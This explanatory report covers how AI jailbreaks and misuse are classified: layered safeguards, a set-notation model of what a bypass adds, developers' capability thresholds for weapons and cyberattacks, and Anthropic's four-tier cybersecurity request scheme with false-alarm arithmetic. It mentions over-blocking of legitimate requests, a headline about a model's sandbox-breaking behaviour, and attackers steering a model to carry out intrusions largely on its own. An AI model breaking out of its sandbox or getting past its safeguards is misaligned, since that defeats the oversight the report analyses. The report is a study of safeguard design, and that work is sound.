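# Narrow jailbreaks and general capabilities: classifying AI misuse and deciding how strongly to respond

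## Jailbreaks, capabilities and dual use

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 after officials learned of a reported jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the jailbreak was narrow and that such a finding was no reason to recall a model. There was no agreed way to settle the dispute because, as Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the AI industry had no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity.

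Jailbreaks are hard to classify partly because "dangerous" can mean different things. It can mean that the safeguards failed badly, that the model behind them could do great harm, or that an attacker gained something new. Any one of these can be true without the others, so we need a few definitions to tell them apart.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text from huge collections, much of it scraped from the internet, and acquires a wide range of abilities, including harmful ones. Later training, on example answers and on people's ratings of answers, curbs the harmful outputs but does not delete the abilities behind them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes these training stages in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and adds that attackers may then try to "recover or re-enable potentially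 harmful capabilities".

That later training is one of several safeguards, the measures that keep a deployed model from helping with misuse. Anthropic lists four layers of them for Fable 5. Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are smaller, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's outputs, and block whatever they classify as harmful. Access controls limit who may use which version of a model. In offline monitoring, Anthropic searches past traffic for patterns of misuse. With the launch of Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

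At launch, Anthropic sent requests that triggered a classifier to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, and told the user it had done so. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic knew some of these requests would be harmless, because it had tuned the classifiers to stop many probably innocent requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones.

Stacking layers like this is usually called defence in depth. No single layer is reliable, but an attacker has to beat several of them, and they fail in different ways. A prompt that overcomes the model's training may still set off a classifier. A prompt that gets past both leaves a record that monitoring can pick up, although by then the attacker has the answer. The earliest chatbots had few of these layers, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes them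 as trivial to jailbreak.

Adding layers of defense makes a bypass harder to find but doesn't rule one out. A classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from examples, and CNAS explains that it learns only an approximation. Better examples make the approximation more accurate, but some harmful prompts will still be classified as harmless, and a patient attacker can search for them. Anthropic agrees that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible, and says it expects people to find jailbreaks for its own models.

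### What a jailbreak leaves unchanged

NIST classifies jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker words the input to get around restrictions on the output. The model itself does not change, so a jailbreak is a failure of the safeguards. A capability is what the underlying model can do when nothing blocks it, and it exists before anyone finds the jailbreak.

Fable 5 is a good illustration, because Anthropic released the same model twice. The system card, the long technical document that Anthropic (2026) published with the release, presents Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one model. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic said at the time that no model in the world had stronger cybersecurity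 capabilities. Yet when the company set Fable 5 to work on offensive cybersecurity tasks with its classifiers on, the model made no progress at all. The whole gap between those two results comes from the safeguards. (Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in that test, so it shows how they handle a plain request and says little about how they hold up under attack.)

Even the people who build the models can easily lose this distinction. Fable 5 can do whatever Mythos 5 can, but its safeguards restrict how customers can use it. Anthropic wrote in its June 30 post that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", which is a fair description of the product with its safeguards but is false in the sense of "capability" used here.

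Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, since complicated ones give it more to cope with, but stronger models tend to lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, given as much time to reason as it could use, lost only 7.7%. Answering multiple-choice questions is different from carrying out an attack, and in a preliminary trial on an agentic task the average loss was 40%, so the loss may still be large for long, many-step work. The researchers, who are at Anthropic, nonetheless advise developers not to rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe to release, and the trend across models supports that advice.

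### Dual use

Most tasks whose blocking is contested are not plainly criminal, so honest users may object if a developer blocks them all. A capability is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that the line between the two is not always easy to draw.

The standard example in cybersecurity is finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an intruder in. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by the large AI developers, calls the use of language models in cybersecurity "inherently dual use" in its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), because the ability that lets an attacker exploit a weakness also lets a defender patch it first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an earlier model of the Mythos line to find 271 vulnerabilities and then fixed them,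 as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. If an intruder had used the model to do the same work before the fixes went out, the resulting list would have shown them where to attack.

Gene therapies often use a harmless virus to enter the body's cells. To improve these carriers, researchers need to know how a change in the virus's genes will affect the way its outer shell assembles. Anthropic tested its models on this using unpublished candidates from a gene therapy company. Without any training for the task, the Mythos-class models predicted the results better than specialised protein models did. Anthropic took this as good news for medicine but also as a warning, because someone could use the same skill to design dangerous viruses. Shell assembly is the simplest trait of its kind to predict, so the test falls far short of showing that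 a model could design such a virus. It does show why a developer cannot block the harmful use by blocking a topic without also losing the medical use.

Whether a dual-use request is harmful depends mostly on who is asking and what they plan to do, but a classifier can only analyze the text. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The developer therefore has to decide which tasks to block for everyone, based on its judgement of the harms and benefits at the time, and that decision can change. Fable 5.1, a later version, is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

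### What a bypass adds

Set notation helps distinguish these concepts. It is this report's own simplification, and none of the published severity schemes uses it.

- **D** is the set of tasks that the safeguards are meant to block. It leaves out the harmless requests that classifiers also stop as a precaution. For simplicity, suppose that the underlying model can do every task in D.
- **J** is the set of tasks that one jailbreak technique unlocks.
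- **A** is the set of tasks that the attacker can already do by other means, such as other AI models, ordinary software tools or published information.

What the technique adds is then

(J ∩ D) \ A

The symbol ∩ keeps only the tasks in both sets, and \ removes the tasks in the set that follows it. So the formula starts with all the tasks the technique unlocks, removes those the safeguards were not meant to prevent, and then removes those the attacker could have done without it, which leaves the tasks the attacker actually gains.

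No technique can unlock more of D than the whole of it. The most that any bypass could add, however clever, is therefore

D \ A

This is an upper limit that depends on the model, what the developer chooses to block and what is available elsewhere. It does not depend on J or on how many jailbreaks people know of.

Suppose the safeguards are meant to block 40 tasks, and an attacker could do 28 of them by other means. A jailbreak that unlocks 5 of the 40, including 4 of those 28, adds 5 − 4 = 1 task to what the attacker can do. The most any jailbreak could add is 40 − 28 = 12. A report that "the jailbreak unlocked five forbidden tasks" would be accurate but overstate the attacker's gain by a factor of five. It would also omit the other 11 tasks that a better jailbreak might add.

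The table compares this case with two others. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of the blocked tasks; here, for simplicity, it unlocks all of them.

| Case | Blocked tasks (D) | Of these, possible by other means | Ceiling (D \ A) | Blocked tasks unlocked (J ∩ D) | Tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technique, strong model | 40 | 28 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Universal technique, strong model | 40 | 28 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
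| Universal technique, weak model | 40 | 39 | 1 | 40 | 1 |

The narrow technique on the strong model and the universal technique on the weak model each add one task, but the two cases otherwise have little in common. The weak model's safeguards failed completely, though this hardly matters. The strong model's safeguards mostly held, and they still block access to many worrying capabilities.

The notation counts tasks as if they were equally bad, when a single one could outweigh the other 11. It also treats each task as either possible or not, so it can't represent a technique that works one time in twenty. A also varies by attacker, since an expert can already do things that a novice cannot. A developer can shrink D by permitting more, as Anthropic did with vulnerability finding. That lowers the ceiling only because anyone can now get the model to do the task by asking, which moves the task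 into A.

### Two questions

How bad a jailbreak is depends on J, specifically how much of D the technique opens and how much of that is new to the attacker. How dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed depends on D \ A. Either can be alarming when the other is not, except that a jailbreak can never add more than the ceiling, D \ A. When the ceiling is low, a jailbreak can be alarming only because of how thoroughly the safeguards failed, which is still worth knowing, particularly if the developer plans to protect a stronger model in the same way.

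The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, though for some models experts were taking longer to find them than before. Because all of these systems had universal jailbreaks, finding one doesn't help identify which systems are dangerous. Whether a universal jailbreak is an emergency depends on what the model can do.

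In the summer of 2026, Fable 5 was close to the opposite case, a model with a high capability ceiling and no known serious jailbreak. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it when it returned to service at the start of July. In August, Anthropic wrote that its own assessments showed the model could give a malicious actor capabilities in biology that were available nowhere else. That finding concerns D \ A, and it would be just as worrying if no one had ever bypassed a classifier.

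The two sides in June may have been answering different questions. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, which in the notation means that the technique added nothing. If that is right, it settles the first question but not the second. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, so it is hard to tell which question officials had in mind. An official could have accepted everything Anthropic said about the technique and still feared the capabilities that a broader one would release.

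Proposals for grading jailbreaks already make part of this separation. CNAS would rate how widely a technique works separately from how dangerous the unlocked content is, and Anthropic's draft scale scores breadth separately from the attacker's gain. But both grade the technique, and neither scores the model's capability ceiling, which requires a different kind of test that measures the model without its safeguards.

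The answers also call for different remedies. Training a classifier to stop a particular technique removes tasks from J but doesn't change D \ A. The ceiling falls when other tools catch up and A grows, but this reduces only the danger that this model adds, not the overall danger.

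## Sorting misuse by field and by scale of harm

The most that a jailbreak could add varies by field, because the same model may be far ahead of other tools in one field and barely better than a search engine in another. Developers therefore test each field separately and set a capability threshold for it, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before it needed stronger safeguards.

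AI developers can base safety thresholds on training compute, risk or capability. Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. A maximum acceptable risk is closer to what people care about but very hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, and reports that they are the most common kind in its members' policies on cyberattacks.

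### Which fields count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets explicit criteria for which capabilities the company tracks closely. A capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three fields meet these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The worry about self-improvement is more about losing control of AI than about misuse by customers. OpenAI is still studying nuclear and radiological weapons, which are on a secondary list.

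Persuasion is on neither list, although it was one of four risks OpenAI tracked in its first framework, in 2023. It doesn't fit the newer criteria well. Propaganda tends to work slowly and its opponents can answer it, so the harm is seldom immediate and not obviously beyond remedy.

European regulators drew up a different list. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four systemic risks, meaning risks of harm to a whole society: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and a Californian law, therefore treats manipulation as a major risk. But the company leaves persuasion out of the document that, OpenAI says, remains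 the foundation of its approach. The lists cover the same models and differ because their writers disagree about whether slow, social harm belongs beside sudden mass death.

Anthropic sets a higher threshold still, catastrophes that could destabilise the world, and leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz calls this omission odd. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does so with Fable 5's classifiers, which block many cybersecurity requests. A field's absence from a company's list of catastrophes is therefore weak evidence that the company doesn't block misuse in it.

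### The wording of the thresholds

Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8.

A model crosses the threshold for *non-novel* weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

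The threshold for *novel* weapons concerns professionals. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that could take a weapon from design to use with the model's help. Without the model, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

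OpenAI has two levels in each field, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

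OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High to the public. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even before release.

Other companies set their thresholds elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026 and found two recurring ideas: a model that lets non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can run a whole attack alone. But Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, Microsoft grades models on four levels beginning with Low, and Meta describes outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. A model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's. Most of these policies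 also focus on unskilled attackers and barely cover expert, well-funded ones, who may be able to do the most damage.

### Where the 2026 models stand

Anthropic has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. It has treated every Mythos model it has assessed since June as having CB-1 capabilities but falling short of CB-2, though less and less comfortably. When it released Mythos 5, the CB-2 decision was a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. It also placed the November model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2, a decision that Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The public Fable models share their Mythos counterparts' ratings. Anthropic considers the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to would-be weapon makers who lack the skills.

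On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating, which is one level higher than its previous models had.

| Model | Developer | Field | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Chemical and biological | CB-1, not CB-2 |
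| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Chemical and biological | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Chemical and biological | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Chemical and biological | Not CB-2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Cybersecurity | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Critical |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for Astra's rating. The model scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether it can produce working attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

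These levels measure only capability, and safeguards can improve as capability grows. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra was therefore harder to misuse, at least by the methods tested, even though it could do more harm.

### Why one rule does not fit every field

In deciding how strictly to block a field, a developer should consider how bad the worst plausible outcome is, how many of the requests are legitimate, and whether the same help benefits defenders as well as attackers. The entries below on legitimate use are rough judgments rather than counts.

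| | Making a biological weapon | Finding software vulnerabilities | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | A pandemic with millions of deaths | Attacks on military or industrial systems, with huge economic damage | A manipulated election; hard to measure |
| Legitimate requests | Almost none for the weapon itself, most of them in neighbouring biology | Probably most | Nearly all |
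| Do defenders gain? | Somewhat, but slowly | Yes, directly | Partly, since they can reply |

A little algebra shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that a share *p* of the requests of some type are harmful, that answering a harmful one does damage *H* on average, and that answering a legitimate one brings a benefit *B*. Blocking the whole type does more good than harm when

pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H)

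The numbers here are invented. If *B* is 1 and *H* is a million, as it might be for help with a biological weapon, blocking is worthwhile once more than about one request in a million is harmful. If *B* is still 1 but *H* is 2, as it might be for a campaign leaflet, more than a third of requests must be harmful. For vulnerability finding, an *H* of 100 puts the cutoff near 1%. But a defender who finds and fixes a flaw also prevents attacks, so *B* should be much larger than 1 there. If *B* is 50, the cutoff rises to a third.

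Nobody knows the real values, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that no solid real-world statistics exist for the risk that AI helps someone build such a weapon. But the cutoffs for weapons and leaflets differ by a factor of more than 300,000, so the two fields would still need separate rules even if the estimates were badly wrong.

No single rule works for every field. If a developer blocked everything that could help an attacker, it would turn away few honest people asking for weapon recipes, but it would also stop people who patch software from getting help to find vulnerabilities, and it would forbid most political speech. If it answered everyone who did not admit to a harmful purpose, speechwriters would be fine, but weapon makers would lie. Some of them could lie well, given that Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several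 states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Actual misuse in this field has also been reported. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, in the Washington Examiner, describes an Anthropic report with several cases of scientific researchers using its models for that purpose.

The amount of help an attacker needs also differs by field. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report assumes that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. If so, an occasional leaked answer is tolerable, and the safeguards mainly have to prevent sustained help. Anthropic admits that the safeguards protect less well against threats that need only a little guidance. In cybersecurity, one working exploit may be all an intruder needs. With persuasion, the harm usually comes from volume and concealment, such as when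 one group runs thousands of fake accounts. No single request reveals this, so watching for patterns across accounts makes more sense than blocking individual texts.

Even within biology, different requests call for different restrictions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's own example of dual use is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom, and similar research could easily be blocked. To address this, Anthropic vets people by field, with separate verification programmes for life scientists and cybersecurity professionals (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

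### The precedent in biosecurity

Biologists had to decide how to sort dangerous work long before AI developers did. US rules relied heavily on a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that the government regulates by name. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile altered the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed many mice that had been vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox does not infect people, and it was not on the list. But it is related to smallpox, so the experiment raised the question of whether someone could alter smallpox in the same way.

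In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed a different way of sorting in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It named seven classes of experiment that should be reviewed because of what they would achieve: making a vaccine ineffective, making a germ resistant to drugs, making it more virulent, making it spread more easily, changing which species it infects, helping it evade detection, or turning an agent or toxin into a weapon. The mousepox work belongs in the first class, even though the original virus is harmless to people.

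Federal policy adopted only half of this idea. Under the 2012 dual-use research policy, an experiment needed oversight if it was likely to have one of seven such effects *and* used one of 15 listed agents, so the mousepox experiment would again have escaped oversight. A 2024 policy lengthened the list and added a category for work that might make any pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. It took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order calling for its revision or replacement within 120 days. That deadline passed in September 2025 with no new policy.

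The government had a reason to keep the list. A laboratory knows which germs are in its freezer, but experts can disagree when they predict whether an experiment will make one of them spread more easily. AI developers face the same trade-off. A classifier that looked for the names of dangerous germs would be simple and consistent, but it would block a student writing about the history of anthrax and miss a request that described a dangerous change without naming anything. A list can't work for novel weapons, because the agent doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's thresholds therefore describe what a model enables people to do, and applying them requires judgment.

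### Vague thresholds, set by the companies

Critics can fairly object that words like "significantly" let a company decide whatever suits it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes much of this in its report on cyber thresholds. It notes that several members use "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining them, so developers must use their own judgment, which makes companies hard to compare.

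Mythos 5.2 is an example of this problem. Before release, Anthropic asked teams of experts to do difficult research tasks with the model's help, including one on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much higher the numbers would have had to be to change that conclusion. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that most of Anthropic's case relied on similar exercises, in which people judged that the model's advice was not good enough.

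Companies can also change their thresholds. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic reworded CB-2 to "better track the threat model of concern". The earlier wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. Two weeks later it released Mythos 5, judged that the model did not meet the new wording, and wrote that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, that might have been enough to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that the new text covers only whether a model replaces scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. The new text may still describe the danger better, but when a company edits its own threshold two weeks before a release, outsiders have no good way to tell whether it did so for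 clarity or for its own convenience.

The Forum replies that no threshold decision should depend on a single test or adjective. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as hacking challenges, simulated networks, probing by experts, and trials that compare people working with and without AI. It also lists specific bottlenecks to check, such as whether a model can discover a zero-day exploit, develop complex malware or attack a hardened target on its own.

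This makes the judgment less arbitrary, because a critic can ask about each bottleneck in turn, but the judgment is still vague. The Forum's test is whether the model does these things "significantly better" than other available tools, and it admits that nobody yet knows what combination of evidence is enough. Some of this vagueness is defensible. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, arguing that they can miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold itself. That is a good reason to keep changing the tests, but not to let the developer alone decide what the results mean.

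Anthropic lets external reviewers read its risk reports, including the parts it withholds from the public, and publish their disagreements. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, welcomes the reports but finds that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. The EU code does not fully solve this problem either, because it names the risks but has each company define its own risk levels.

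Astra is the best evidence that these thresholds can constrain a company. OpenAI declared that the model had reached the top level, delayed parts of its development and release, and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. But OpenAI also decided what protection was sufficient, and it released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Its earlier policy looked stricter. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI used to say it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". That limit also depended on the company's own estimate of the risk, which is why some proposals would put the hazard scale into law.

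## Sorting cybersecurity requests from benign to prohibited

Capability thresholds apply to a model as a whole, so a developer whose model crosses one still has to decide which requests to block. This is hard in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In July 2026, soon after Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published the scheme behind the model's cybersecurity classifiers. It sorts requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, with a long list of examples for each. The lists describe how the classifiers are supposed to behave, but the classifiers don't always behave that way, and Anthropic expects to revise the lists.

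### The four categories

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power grid; hijacking internet traffic | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; breaking out of a virtual machine | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find; scanning public systems; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
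| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs | Allow; a block is probably a false alarm |

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. In a penetration test, a system's owner hires people to try to break in. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a system to make it do something its owner doesn't want, such as letting an intruder in.

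The categories depend more on what the user wants to do than on how alarming the topic sounds. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign because that is how defenders learn to detect it, but writing or improving it is prohibited.

Some online crime falls outside the scheme. A deceptive email that installs malicious software is a prohibited cybersecurity use, but one that only tricks the victim into sending money counts as fraud. Anthropic handles some of these other harms with separate classifiers. A user who got Fable 5 to write the second email would have found a gap outside the cybersecurity classifiers.

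### Two rules for drawing the lines

Anthropic gives a different reason for each of the two categories that it blocks outright.

Anthropic prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders. A new ransomware program, for example, could earn a criminal gang a living but is almost useless to a hospital's IT department. Anthropic admits that the difference is not always so large. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software or copying data out of a network to check whether their own alarms go off. Anthropic prohibits both anyway because they often appear in real attacks and can do enough harm to outweigh the real benefit to defenders.

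How to treat a high-risk dual-use request depends on who is doing the work and what authorization they have. A penetration tester and a criminal may both get into a network, give themselves more privileges and move from one machine to the next, but the tester has the owner's permission. Looking for weaknesses in a power station's control system is high-risk dual use, while using those weaknesses to disrupt the power supply is prohibited.

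Criminals and spies already use AI for the actions in this category. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. Suspected state-backed attackers used Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, and the model did most of the work on its own.

According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, security professionals could apply to have the high-risk blocks lifted on those weaker models, but the ordinary application could not lift a prohibition. By October, Anthropic had replaced this arrangement with several levels of vetted access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives examples of what remains off limits at every level, and they are mostly outcomes, such as extortion and physical damage, rather than techniques. That makes sense because,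 once Anthropic has checked that a team is authorized to attack a system, the technique is weaker evidence of whether the work is legitimate.

### Why vulnerability finding is in two categories

Looking for software flaws is low-risk if other models or tools can already find them, and high-risk if other widely available models could not easily do so. Anthropic calls the high-risk kind "high-uplift" vulnerability finding.

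Anthropic starts from the security profession's long-held view, shared by the US government, that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. If many models can find a flaw, attackers can find it without Fable 5, so blocking Fable 5 from finding it mainly stops the software's owner from fixing it. In the notation used earlier, finding that flaw already belongs to A, so a jailbreak that unlocks it adds nothing. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, blocking it also keeps the flaw from attackers, at least until another model can find it too. Anthropic was especially cautious about very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify.

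Later figures suggest how much falls on each side of this line. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test. The weaker Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Anthropic also says that an unnamed security firm checked the bugs Mythos had found, and that one in six had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. Under the July rule, finding that sixth would be high-risk and finding the rest low-risk. One firm's experience is weak evidence, but it fits the benchmark, and both suggest that other models can also find most of what a leading model finds.

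The rule would be hard to apply even with perfect figures. Someone who asks a model to check a file for flaws doesn't know what the model will find, and the request contains no clue. A classifier that also checks the answer can detect that the model found a flaw, but not whether a rival model would have found it too. The correct category also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

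Anthropic seems to have largely abandoned the distinction within two months. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September model, says that anyone may use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text of a program. But the underlying model did much better than Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests in the same document, so it could presumably find flaws that Opus 5 could not. The July rule would have classed some of that work as high-risk.

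Anthropic says Fable 5.1 still blocks vulnerability scanning of binaries, the compiled form in which customers usually receive commercial software. One plausible reason for treating binaries differently from source code is that companies seldom share their source code with outsiders, so having it is some evidence of permission to test it. But anyone who buys the program has the binary. For open-source software, having the code is no evidence of permission, because anyone can download it.

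### The safety margin

Much of the low-risk category falls within what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting more false alarms so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

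Widening the margin can sharply increase the number of benign requests blocked. As an invented example, suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A strict threshold, which blocks only requests that look quite dangerous, catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the benign ones. A wider margin catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%.

| | Strict threshold | Wider margin | Change |
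|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 | +40 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 | +39,960 |

The wider margin stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each.

If blocking a legitimate request loses all the benefit of answering it, *B*, the wider margin is worthwhile only when the damage from answering a harmful request, *H*, is more than 999 times *B*. In the previous section's invented values, *H* was 100 times *B* for vulnerability finding and a million times *B* for biological weapons, so the same margin would be far too wide for vulnerability finding and easily justified for biological weapons.

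When Fable 5 blocks a request, however, a weaker model answers instead, so the user loses only part of the benefit. If that answer is worth 90% as much, blocking 999 harmless requests loses about 100 *B*, and the vulnerability case comes close to breaking even. The weaker model may help an attacker too, so *H* should count only the extra damage that Fable 5's answer would allow.

The wider margin also forces attackers to make more attempts, a benefit the table leaves out. If each attempt at a harmful request had a fixed, independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average against the strict threshold and 100 against the wider margin. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer. More attempts also give Anthropic's monitoring more to detect.

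In the example, about 91% of blocked requests are harmless even with the strict threshold, and 98% are harmless with the wider margin. Treating everyone who triggers a block as a suspect would be unfair, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a block does not in itself mean the user has broken the rules.

Published figures for real systems are hard to compare with the invented ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a method in which Fable 5 assesses each conversation for misuse just after it responds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of those that the classifier marked as high priority. This monitoring tool runs too late to block an answer, and its results were measured against another classifier's ratings. Still, they suggest that catching 95% at a 1% false-alarm rate, as in the example, may be optimistic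 outside the most serious cases.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief described this as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, and said they had seen many more false alarms on legitimate security work. But the figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, and it covers people writing marketing copy as well as people fixing security flaws. The rate of false alarms among security workers could still be very high.

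A developer can block fewer harmless requests without narrowing the margin, either by training a more accurate classifier or by deciding that some requests no longer need blocking. Anthropic did both for Fable 5.1 and told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from permitting vulnerability finding, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers became.

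### Can a developer block attacks without weakening defence?

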